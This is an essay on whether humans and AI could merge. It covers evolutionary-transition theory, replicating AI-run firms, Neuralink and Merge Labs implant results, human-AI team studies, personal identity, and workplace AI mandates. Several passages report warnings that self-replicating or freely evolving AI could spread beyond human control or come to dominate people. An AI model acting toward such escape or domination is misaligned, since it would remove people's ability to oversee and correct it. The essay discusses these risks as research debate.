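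A child's genes are fixed at conception, but her family's AI can change a week later. A person born in 2026 will probably outlive dozens of models, so little of the system she inherited may remain by the time she has children. To count as an inheritance, something would have to last about 30 years. A long personal record might last that long if each new model could read it. But the underlying model would be much the same for everyone who used the same company's service, and selection cannot act on a feature that all human-AI pairs share.

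Rainey's 2023 discussion of the microbes that live in and on us offers a good standard for whether humans and AI could evolve as a unit. He says a person and their microbes would do so if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and none moved between people afterwards. AI falls much further short of that standard than microbes do, because companies copy the same model to millions of unrelated people and can update it for all of them at once.

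Whole cultures have the same problem, and they also rarely divide into daughter cultures. If two rival countries use the same company's model, an improvement made for one may soon reach the other. Countries could make each combination of people and AI more distinct by building separate systems and stopping people and software from crossing the border, but that would not make the cultures reproduce.

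Firms look more promising. In his 2026 paper, Rainey says businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. AI might change this by holding a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods in a form that somebody can copy. The copy could start up elsewhere, recruit new people and run a firm much like the original. The market would then favour firms that were good at producing successful copies of themselves.

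Schönfeldt develops the same idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. He proposes that firms in which people and AI agents work as colleagues could replicate, because the agents can copy themselves and what they have learned, while the firm hires people wherever it still needs them. He says that most organisations do not replicate now because training people and transferring a structure costs too much, and he describes his results as preliminary. Rainey's paper thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about business, so the two accounts are not independent.

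A firm that spreads in this way may only be growing, not reproducing. When Albert Heijn opens another shop, the new one resembles the old ones and uses the same software. But it does not open shops of its own, and head office can close it or change its software. It is more like a new branch on a tree than a new tree. The firm would come closer to reproducing if the copies had separate owners and budgets, developed independently and produced further copies without the original's permission.

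Even then, it is unclear that the people would be part of what reproduced. An employee's children do not normally join the firm, and her genes do not affect what the next firm is like. Schönfeldt says that success in business would raise the evolutionary fitness of the individuals inside, but evolutionary fitness means having descendants, and people who work for a profitable firm do not necessarily have more children. Only the organisation and its AI pass from firm to firm, with jobs for people to fill. In that respect employees would be less secure than mitochondria. Every new human cell gets its mitochondria from its parent cell, whereas a new firm could hire anybody, or nobody if it no longer needed people.

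Models of the process have not yet settled these questions. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the possibility that human-AI pairs could become a new unit of selection over long periods, and outlines a mathematical framework for studying it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people and AI as evolving populations. It acknowledges that real selection on AI may act through the organisations that build and deploy it, and that several quantities in the model are hard to estimate.

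### Replies and objections

Rainey's 2023 paper appeared in a special journal issue on human transitions. The issue's editors, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, say in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023) that the subject raises "interesting and controversial" questions. Some researchers who have since replied accept the framework but think it leaves out something important.

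Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks whether a human–AI individual would also have something like a single mind. He presents this as supplementing Rainey and Hochberg's proposal, not refuting it. A group can evolve as a unit without thinking as one, as many biological groups do, and people and AI could come to think together without reproducing together.

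Shi describes five levels of integration. At the first, a person uses AI for a task and could give it up without changing their mental habits. At the second, which he says is already common, AI organises information for someone who still sets the goals and judges the results. At the third, which he considers to be emerging, the person and AI develop stable routines in which each responds to the other. At the fourth, which he thinks some AI agents may allow, they have a shared history that affects what both do later. At the fifth, they would jointly keep and revise memories that guided the person's thinking in many areas of life, though nobody has established that this happens.

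Shi suggests how researchers could look for the strongest kind of integration. Suppose a man keeps a diary with an AI. It would be some evidence of this integration if his recollections change the AI's record, the record changes what he later remembers, and both changes affect how he plans and feels. If he merely feels lost without the diary, that is evidence of dependence. Shi points out that a driver may be helpless without satellite navigation even though the device remains outside her mind.

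Other biologists worry less about merging with AI than about AI evolving by itself. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems compete in an open environment and the survivors reproduce. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry, who helped draw up the list of major transitions, warned that the next one might be AI replacing or at least dominating people. Rainey shares some of this concern, and warned in the magazine *Max Planck Research* (2023) that self-replicating AI could spread rapidly beyond human control.

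The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but replied that Müller and his colleagues overstate how close it is. An essay on the website Human Progress gives one reason for doubt. People domesticate animals by controlling their breeding, and breeders have made most dogs gentle by not letting the aggressive ones reproduce. So far, companies choose which AI models to copy, so AI is more like dogs than wolves. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which lack of full certainty is no reason to delay affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm.

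That principle supports taking precautions, but it does not show that Boudry is wrong about the timing. The dispute still matters for Rainey's argument, because replicating AI would have to become an evolving population before it could join people in a partnership of equals. Müller and his colleagues want humans to keep complete control over AI reproduction, which would close this route but leave open the one through inherited AI, in which parents, companies or governments do all the copying.

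### Governance and lost autonomy

In PNAS, Rainey and Hochberg described their question as "more speculative" than the usual ones about whether AI is safe and shares human values. In 2026 Rainey again called the analysis of human–AI relations speculative. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), his paper clarifies how people could recognise a transition but does not predict one. The institute planned a workshop on the subject for November 2026.

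Rainey has wanted a public debate since his 2023 paper, according to a release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. He worried that a state, or a political or religious group, might interfere with the information parents passed to their children and bias the devices towards its own goals. This is a serious weakness in his scheme for inherited AI, since the government that enforced the copying would be well placed to interfere. But because the scheme needs a law to enforce the copying, a parliament could prevent that version of the merger by not passing one.

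Persistent AI needs no such law, so people could drift into depending on it. Rainey and Hochberg say in their 2025 release that the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. They think people need to work out how AI should interact with them and who is responsible for what. The speed of AI development makes this difficult, and it is unclear whether existing tools are good enough, according to heise's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*.

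Hochberg is not very worried about the loss of autonomy. He says in the release that a merger would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of life's great transitions reduced autonomy and still produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. But the parts may fare badly even if the larger organism is stable.

Rainey's 2026 paper is bleaker. He writes that the parts have gradually lost autonomy in every known transition, and that the lineage that starts a transition is not guaranteed a commanding position. People might end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, despite having invented AI. By autonomy he mainly means biological autonomy, the only kind that genes, cells and bacteria had.

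The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer towards both cooperative integration and continued human agency. If Rainey is right that the parts lose their autonomy in every full transition, people who wanted both would have to stop before the merger was complete. Neither he nor Hochberg says when they should stop.

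People could also lose personal autonomy without any evolutionary transition. Rainey expects that firms built around copyable AI would select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines and decisions. An ordinary employer could do that today with its existing software, without producing any daughter firms.

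## Brain–computer links as a way to keep pace with AI

Rainey's human–AI individuals would take many generations to evolve. A brain–computer interface, which reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it without using the muscles or senses, might join people to machines within one lifetime. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who both lead AI companies, have argued that such a link could help people keep up with AI. The link would carry a person's thoughts and intentions, unlike the implants in Clynes and Kline's cyborg, which regulated the body without the person's attention.

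### Licklider's partnership

The hope of thinking jointly with a computer is much older than either man's company. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) begins with a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree needs the wasp to reproduce, and the wasp needs the tree for food because its larva lives and feeds in the fig's ovary. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would one day be "coupled together very tightly" in a similar way. He meant quick exchanges through better displays, programming languages and memory, not brain implants. The comparison overstates the dependence he proposed, since a scientist could still work without a computer but the wasp cannot live without figs.

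Licklider's main evidence was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, each of which defined the speech-to-noise ratio differently. He spent several hours converting the figures and a few seconds seeing what they showed. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose what to attempt based on how much clerical work it needed. He acknowledged that one man's observations of himself are weak evidence.

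He therefore proposed a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations that the programs did not cover. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, plot graphs and look things up. He distinguished this symbiosis from machines that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and from nearly automatic systems that keep a few human operators for the jobs that engineers failed to automate.

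In *Homo Cyberneticus*, Rekimoto (2019) calls those two arrangements promising directions for technology and suggests treating AI as an integrated part of a person. He built a system that produces a voice from ultrasound images of the inside of the mouth. The user hears the result and adjusts the silent movements of his tongue, so his brain and the artificial network form a single feedback loop. This is closer to a cyborg than to Licklider's fig and wasp, because the result is one enlarged person rather than two partners.

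Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines would eventually do most of the thinking, and he described the years before that as a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, although he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He thought the years of partnership would be the most creative in history, but he did not suggest that it would protect anyone after they ended.

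### The case for merging

Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both suggested linking brains to computers to keep pace with AI, for different reasons. Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. When it presented its technology in 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough link would let them "go along for the ride". On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he said that for an AI, communicating with a person at a few bits a second would be like talking to a tree. He also thought that AI would serve people's wishes better if they could express more of them. He is mainly concerned with output, because people can read a screen much faster than they can type a reply.

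In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so he would prefer "one team" whose members care about each other. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guesses, people will be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and has no further role once the main system is running.

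The merge Altman describes could involve electrodes in the brain or simply a close friendship with a chatbot. He believed it had already begun, because phones direct what we do, social media feeds determine how we feel, and he found the algorithms very hard to resist himself. If humans and machines are starting to form one team, these examples suggest that the humans have little say in it.

A fast link also would not give a person and an AI the same aims, just as reading a victim's thoughts would not make a conman more honest. Musk's point about expressing more wishes applies best to an AI that is already trying to do what people want but lacks information. Giving it that information would be progress on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend), but would not help much with a system that had other aims. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in The Merge*, replied that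 Altman's idea assumes the machines will want to bring us with them.

An engineer could try to build that willingness in, but the safety would then come from the AI's aims, not the link. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a more limited case for an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", as one of several breakthroughs people may need to keep a collective grasp on the world. This case depends on whether a link would help people understand and direct what machines do, which researchers could partly measure.

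### What the implants can do

Neuralink's results so far are medical. A surgeon removes a small disc of skull, and a robot sews threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons and software converts it into cursor movement. The company had 21 participants in January 2026, in trials across the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that in July 2024 Musk forecast about a thousand patients by 2026. No health authority has approved the device for general use.

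The first of them, Noland Arbaugh, lost the use of his limbs in a swimming accident and spent eight years working a computer with a stick in his mouth. Since January 2024 he has been able to move a cursor by thinking, and has gone back to studying. Some of the threads slipped out of his brain within weeks, and engineers had to change their algorithms to restore his control. Neuralink says signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after it made corrections, and that the device has caused no serious harm.

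More recently, the implants have helped people who cannot speak. Neuralink announced on 28 October 2026 that one participant had produced 75 words a minute in their first week. According to *«Телепатия»* (2026), the system drew on a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got about 6% of words wrong. During 72 hours at the home of a man who has lost his speech, engineers also connected his implant to his phone so that he could call his wife and talk to her in a synthetic voice. He could also imagine saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, would carry it out on his computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2026) notes that these features are prototypes that one person has tried, and that the company has published no figures on their accuracy or reliability.

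University teams have published peer-reviewed results that are as good or better in some respects. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two people who typed at home by attempting finger movements. One reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. A speech implant in a man with the muscle-wasting disease ALS gets fewer than 3 per cent of words wrong, and he estimates he uses it 70 hours a week, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man with ALS*.

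None of this is yet a merger with AI. Vance, in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile of Arbaugh that shares its title with Altman's post, writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". But the man Vance describes moves a cursor, so he reaches a chatbot through the same kind of window as everyone else. The Debrief's *Neuralink's first human trials mark one year of control through telepathy* explains that the "telepathy" in the company's advertising means controlling devices, not reading thoughts or passing them to other people. The Grok agent comes closest to a merger. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink presents it as a first illustration of what a faster link would make possible, but a person who can talk could give the same order to a phone.

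An implant can be wonderful for a paralysed patient whose alternative is a mouth stick or silence. Neuralink plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, but they can already speak and use both hands, and nothing in the trials so far shows that they would gain anything.

Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that he would not have anything implanted in his head, but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer. He co-founded Merge Labs, which is trying to make this possible without surgery on brain tissue. OpenAI announced its investment in the company in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). Bain Capital and the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell also invested in the first round, which Bloomberg put at $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface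 developer Merge Labs* (2026).

Merge Labs intends to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to reach deep into the brain with methods such as ultrasound, according to its launch post, quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman*. The molecules may be essential because ultrasound usually detects brain activity through changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons by a second or more. Dictating a sentence that way would be slow. The company is still in an early research phase, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, and a product may be years or decades away.

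### How fast people think

El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reproduces a post of 30 October 2026 in which Musk wrote that the output of Neuralink's implant would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Whether it can depends on whether people think faster than they can speak or type. If they do, a link to the brain could make communication much faster, but it would help little if thinking is the slow part.

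In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared how fast people take in information with how fast they act on it. They measured information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. People solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and professional players of fast video games reach similar rates. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, but people act on almost none of it.

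The same conversion, at 5 bits a word, gives a rough comparison of other ways to produce words. The neurosurgeon Edward Chang, quoted by UCSF (2021), puts speech at up to 150 or 200 words a minute. The figure for phones comes from Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors*, and the figure for the older speech implant comes from *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*, by Stanford's Wu Tsai Neuro.

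| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second, roughly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.8 | Brown University |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3 | Live in the Future |
| Neuralink implant, imagined finger movements | up to 40 | 3.3 | Tesla Mag |
| Earlier speech implant | 62 | 5.2 | Stanford's Wu Tsai Neuro |
| Neuralink speech implant, one person | 75 | 6.3 | *«Телепатия»* |
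| Very good typing | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Ordinary speech | up to 150–200 | 12.5–16.7 | UCSF |

The best of these implants is about twice as fast as typing on a phone and about half as fast as talking. Neuralink's target for its speech trial is 140 words a minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). That speed would let a patient converse again, but no faster than other people do.

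Cursor control looks more impressive. In 2017 three people with an earlier implant reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. A Neuralink participant has now reached 11.32, while able-bodied people using a mouse typically manage 8 to 10. But these bits measure how quickly a user can select targets on a screen. If the user has to click one particular square out of 1,000, each correct click conveys about 10 bits, so a score of 11.32 means slightly more than one correct click a second. This takes skill, but the user only has to point at a target the computer has chosen. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that laboratories use different tasks and formulas, and that the 11.32 record comes from the company's own report.

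Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through a Neuralink implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, replied in 2025 that the brain works faster than this and that the estimate ignores how it continuously controls the body without deliberate thought. They are probably right about the brain, since a tennis player's nervous system makes many adjustments during one stroke. It is less clear that sending those adjustments to an AI would help the player tell it what she wants.

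A better reply for Musk is that some thoughts may take a long time to put into words. An architect might picture a staircase in a moment but need ten minutes to describe it, and a link that captured the picture would be much faster than speech. Nobody has shown that a link can capture anything so detailed, or that the architect's mental picture is as complete as it feels to her.

Neuralink has taken a small step in this direction with software that predicts which object on the screen the user is aiming for and moves the cursor straight to it, instead of having the cursor follow an imagined hand movement. Some of the speed therefore comes from predicting what the user intends. This hardly matters for a button on a screen, since the user can see a mistake and correct it. With a whole letter or a business plan, the user would be approving the machine's version of what they wanted, and at a high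 enough speed they might not have time to check it.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of AI, doubted the value of implants for healthy people in *Superintelligence* (2014), because surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and people can get most of the benefits from devices outside the body. The eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large area of the brain is specialised for interpreting them. Bostrom argued that sending more data would not make anyone think or learn much faster, because understanding the data takes longer than receiving it.

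Musk's supporters can answer that Bostrom's figure for the eyes measures input, whereas Musk worries mostly about output. This is a fair point, but Zheng and Meister's estimate covers output and suggests that it can't improve much. Merge Labs has a more direct answer to the danger of surgery, if its method works, but it would still have to show that the result was better than a screen and a microphone.

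### A faster machine and a slower person

Even a link that did speed people up might not let them keep pace. Suppose a task takes one hour of human work followed by nine hours of machine work. If machines become 100 times faster, their part takes a little over five minutes, and the human part grows from 10 per cent of the total time to 92 per cent.

A brain link that halved the time a person spends on her hour's work would reduce the total to 0.59 hours, and removing her would reduce it to 0.09 hours. The link would make the team nearly twice as fast, but the machine alone would still be more than six times as fast as the linked team. The person would have to do her hour's work in about half a minute to add no more than a tenth to the machine's time.

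The assumption that a link would halve the human part is also generous. A link saves the time people spend typing, pointing and perhaps reading, but an hour of human work usually includes a lot of thinking too. If communication takes 12 minutes of the hour, a link that eliminated it would leave 48 minutes of human work, and the whole task would still take 0.89 hours.

Engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out that the part of a job that has not been sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. By Licklider's timesheet, preparation took 85 per cent of his working time. If a computer had done it instantly, he would have finished nearly seven times as fast, and a faster computer could not have improved on that. As the computer in his partnership sped up the preparation, the human part of the work would therefore have taken a larger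 share of the total time.

This only matters if people are in a race. A planning committee is much slower than a builder, but most towns still want one because it decides what the builder may do. If the human hour in the example is spent choosing the goal and checking the result, cutting it is different from buying a faster computer, because it leaves out part of the work. But someone who cut that hour would finish far ahead of a rival who kept it, and customers might not notice the difference until something went wrong.

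### Whether teams beat machines alone

The argument for keeping people involved would be stronger if people and machines together did better work than machines alone. Chess is the best-known test. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue the year before, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that also included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov credited their method of working with the machines, since other entrants included stronger players and had better computers.

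For some years after that, a skilled team could probably still improve on a chess program. Programs have since become far stronger than any human player. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help, nearly all games at the top level end in draws. This suggests that humans have little left to contribute, though it doesn't prove that they contribute nothing, because a draw may also be the correct result of perfect play. In chess, at least, Licklider's interim seems to have lasted closer to 15 years than 500.

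*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, human–AI pairs did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to help when the person was better, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better, apparently because people often could not tell when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. Pairs did relatively well at creating things such as text and images, and relatively badly at making decisions.

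The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most used much weaker AI than people have now. Stronger AI does not obviously help the case for human–AI teams, because the results were worst where the AI outperformed people, and it now does so on more tasks.

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 British adults descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong. Chatbots given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, but people who consulted the same chatbots named one less than 35 per cent of the time. They did no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Many chatbot users left out important symptoms, and some ignored a correct suggestion.

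Communication between person and machine was clearly the weak point, but a faster channel would not have helped much, because the participants had time to type the symptoms they left out and did not know those symptoms mattered. The chatbots were models from 2024. A current one might ask better questions, but that improvement would come from the AI and not from a faster connection.

In 2025, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues found that groups of doctors and language models diagnosed medical cases more accurately than groups of doctors alone or models alone. They took more than 2,100 cases that doctors had already diagnosed, had five language models diagnose them too, and combined the answers by computer. The mixed groups were more accurate because doctors and models made different mistakes, so when the models missed a diagnosis, a doctor often got it right.

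The doctors in this study never spoke to the models. They were useful because they reached their answers independently, and a close link might remove that advantage. A doctor whose implant suggested the AI's diagnosis as she walked into the room would probably start making the AI's mistakes as well as her own. If people's remaining contribution is a second opinion, linking their thoughts more closely to the machine's may be a poor way to preserve it.

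### Whether the merged person would still be you

A much deeper merger, in which more and more of a person's thinking moves into the machine, might get around the problem of speed. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher of mind Susan Schneider objects that this may kill the person. If surgeons gradually replaced parts of someone's brain with chips, nobody knows whether the chips would support conscious experience. Even if they did, the resulting being might not be the same person.

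Turchin and Joslyn's view of a person as a pattern does not settle whether someone would survive merging with a machine because, as Schneider points out, an enhancement changes the pattern. Anyone who shares their view therefore needs to explain which changes a person survives, and she finds no principled place to draw the line. A pattern can also be copied, and if a company made two copies of someone, they could not both be that one person. Schneider does not claim to have proved that merging is fatal, but she thinks the uncertainty is a reason for great caution about a procedure whose customers hope to survive.

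Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* applies a similar worry to the whole species, arguing that Altman's good outcome would involve the "complete disappearance of humanity". Altman does write that we will be the first species to design its own descendants. Parents don't usually regard having descendants as either extinction or their own survival. Altman offers the merge as a way for humans to stay on the same team as AI.

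Schneider's objection has little force against present devices. Neuralink's implant reads from Noland Arbaugh's motor cortex and leaves the rest of his brain working as before, and no one seriously suggests that he became a different person when he received it in January 2024. People with cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators, which send signals into the nervous system, also remain themselves for every ordinary purpose. A defender of merging can add that people change enormously between the ages of five and fifty and still remain the same people. Schneider could answer that slow change may only make the loss of the original person harder to notice.

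The philosopher Derek Parfit had already given the most radical reply to Schneider in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has memories, intentions and a character connected in the right way with ours, rather than identity itself. If he is right, a merged being that remembered your life and cared about your children might be about as good as your surviving, whether or not it was strictly you.

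How reassuring this is depends on how much of the thinking the person still does. In the 10-hour task, a person who does an hour of the thinking remains recognisably herself but slows the machine down. To keep pace, she would have to hand nearly all of that hour to the machine. The combined mind might still have her memories, but most of its plans and judgements would come from a system that a company had trained and could retrain. The psychological connections Parfit describes would then be mainly to that system.

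## Reliance on AI today: when use stops being optional

Hardly anyone has a brain implant, but hundreds of millions of people use AI through a phone or laptop. Most of them could presumably stop tomorrow, but if the necessity claim is right, they are losing that option. The best way to test the claim is to look at what happens to people who try to stop using AI or never start.

### Four ways to lose the choice

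People may feel they have to use AI because their rivals do. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of chatbots in South Korea to go without them for four working days. One of them, a graduate student in electrical engineering, had once thought that using a chatbot was cheating, but now thought that "you're the only one losing out if you don't". His remark is good evidence that he feels the pressure, but not that someone who resisted it would fall behind.

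An organisation can also make people use AI by removing the old way of doing a task. At the American software company Salesforce, employees can request paid leave only through an AI agent, according to Hindustan Times' *Tech firms aren't just encouraging workers to use AI. They're enforcing It*. Joe Inzerillo, a Salesforce executive, said the company lets people try tools freely until enough of them use one, "and then the mandate comes", so voluntary use by some employees can lead to a requirement for all of them.

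Employers sometimes require staff to use AI, even where the old methods still work. In mid-2025 a Microsoft executive told staff that using AI was "no longer optional" and urged managers to consider it when judging performance, according to ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad, wait until AI mandates start*. The consulting firm Accenture has reportedly told senior staff that promotion will depend partly on regular use of AI. Reporters wrote that Meta's new review system would take AI use into account, but a spokesperson told IT Brew, for *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026), that the company looks at the impact of the tools and not at how much people use them.

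Finally, people may lose the skills they need to do without AI, or never acquire them. The best-known possible case involves Polish endoscopists, doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that these doctors found fewer growths in unassisted examinations after their clinics introduced AI. Other researchers dispute whether the doctors had lost any skill.

These four kinds of pressure differ in how easily they could be removed. Salesforce could quickly bring back a leave form, and Microsoft could withdraw its memo. Competition is harder to undo because no single firm or worker controls it. Even if employers, rivals and customers all agreed to go back, people would still have to relearn the skills they had lost. One pressure can also lead to another. An engineer who uses AI only because her manager insists gets less practice at working without it, and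 after some years she might need it even if her manager stopped insisting.

### Riders and centaurs

The German engineers Flemisch and Baltzer (2022) distinguish reversible from non-reversible symbiosis between people and technology in *Are Rider-Horse or Centaurs intelligent Human Systems Integration?* A rider and a horse have a reversible relationship because they can separate and each manage alone. A centaur, the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth, cannot be divided without killing it. In biological terms, the rider and horse are facultative partners, while the centaur's two halves are obligate ones.

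Flemisch and Baltzer explain the difference by where an ability is kept. Suppose a person with fur starts wearing wool from a sheep. If she keeps her fur, she can give up the wool. If she loses her fur, only the sheep can provide warmth, and she cannot leave it without freezing. They describe satellite navigation as partially reversible, because heavy use can weaken a driver's own sense of direction without destroying it. This may be as harmless as forgetting how to ride a horse, which hardly anyone now needs to do, or it may be dangerous, for example if an enemy jams the signal.

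The definition of a non-reversible symbiosis requires that neither partner can act without the other, but the example given for it requires only that one partner has lost the ability to act alone. The weaker condition is more useful for AI, where the dependence may be one-sided.

They also write that human fur gradually disappeared as people wore more clothes, which probably gets the order wrong. Genetic evidence suggests that our ancestors lost most of their body hair more than a million years ago, while the lice that live in clothing seem to have evolved within the last 200,000 years or so. People came to depend on clothes largely by moving to places where nobody could live without them. Dependence on AI could grow in the same way. A small firm that uses AI to take on ten times as many clients could not serve them all by hand, even though its staff still know how to do the work.

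Of the four pressures, only the loss of skill makes a relationship non-reversible in Flemisch and Baltzer's sense. The Salesforce employee who has to ask an AI agent for a day off is still in a reversible relationship, even though her employer won't let her end it.

### A game between two firms

Economists use simple games to show how competition can make people do something none of them wants. Suppose two firms sell the same service and each must decide whether to adopt AI. The table gives one firm's yearly earnings, in any unit of money, and the other firm faces the same figures.

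| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not adopt | 10 | 6 |
| Firm adopts | 12 | 8 |

If the rival does not adopt, the firm earns 12 by adopting and 10 by holding out. If the rival does adopt, the firm earns 8 by adopting and 6 by holding out. The firm therefore earns 2 more by adopting, whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The firms could promise each other not to adopt, but each would gain 2 by breaking the promise.

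Now suppose each firm earns 11 instead of 8 when both adopt, perhaps because AI lets them serve customers they used to turn away. Each firm still earns more by adopting, whether its rival stays out (12 instead of 10) or adopts too (11 instead of 6). The firms have no more choice than before, but both earn more than they did without AI. So showing that people have to use AI is not enough to show that it harms them.

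Skill loss makes it harder to stop using AI. If both firms have adopted AI and one goes back to the old methods, it earns 6. If its staff have forgotten them, it might earn only 3.

| | Earnings if both use AI | Earnings of a firm that quits alone | Cost of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves both worse off, skill kept | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| AI leaves both worse off, skill lost | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| AI leaves both better off, skill kept | 11 | 6 | 5 |
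| AI leaves both better off, skill lost | 11 | 3 | 8 |

A firm that gives up AI loses 5 both in a bad arrangement, where its staff have lost their skill, and in a good one, where they have kept it. A manager who says her firm could not possibly give up AI might therefore be in either arrangement.

Skill loss can also make it harder for firms to agree to quit AI together. While their staff still have their skill, two firms can both quit and go from 8 back to 10. But if each firm loses 3 from lost skill, as the lone quitter did, quitting together gives them only 7. If the staff then take a year to relearn the work, each firm is 1 worse off that year and 2 better off every year after. The agreement is still worth making, but only for firms that can withstand a bad year and trust each other to get through it.

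The game assumes that firms know what AI is worth to them, but they may not. A security executive told IT Brew that the emphasis on using AI tools was a side effect of "corporate FOMO", the fear of missing out. Programmers can also misjudge the benefit. In a trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. If managers make the same mistake, firms could feel forced to adopt tools that do not yet benefit them, and their employees would still be under pressure to use them.

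### Whether people lose skill

The Polish study compared the three months before four clinics began using AI routinely with the three months after. The software marks anything in the camera image that looks like a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues counted how often 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations done without the software. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent in 795 examinations before to 22.4 per cent in 648 after, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

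A missed adenoma can become a cancer, so a fall of this size would be serious if lost skill caused it. But the study did not assign clinics or patients at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they were likely to have, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two other measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become worse at spotting growths.

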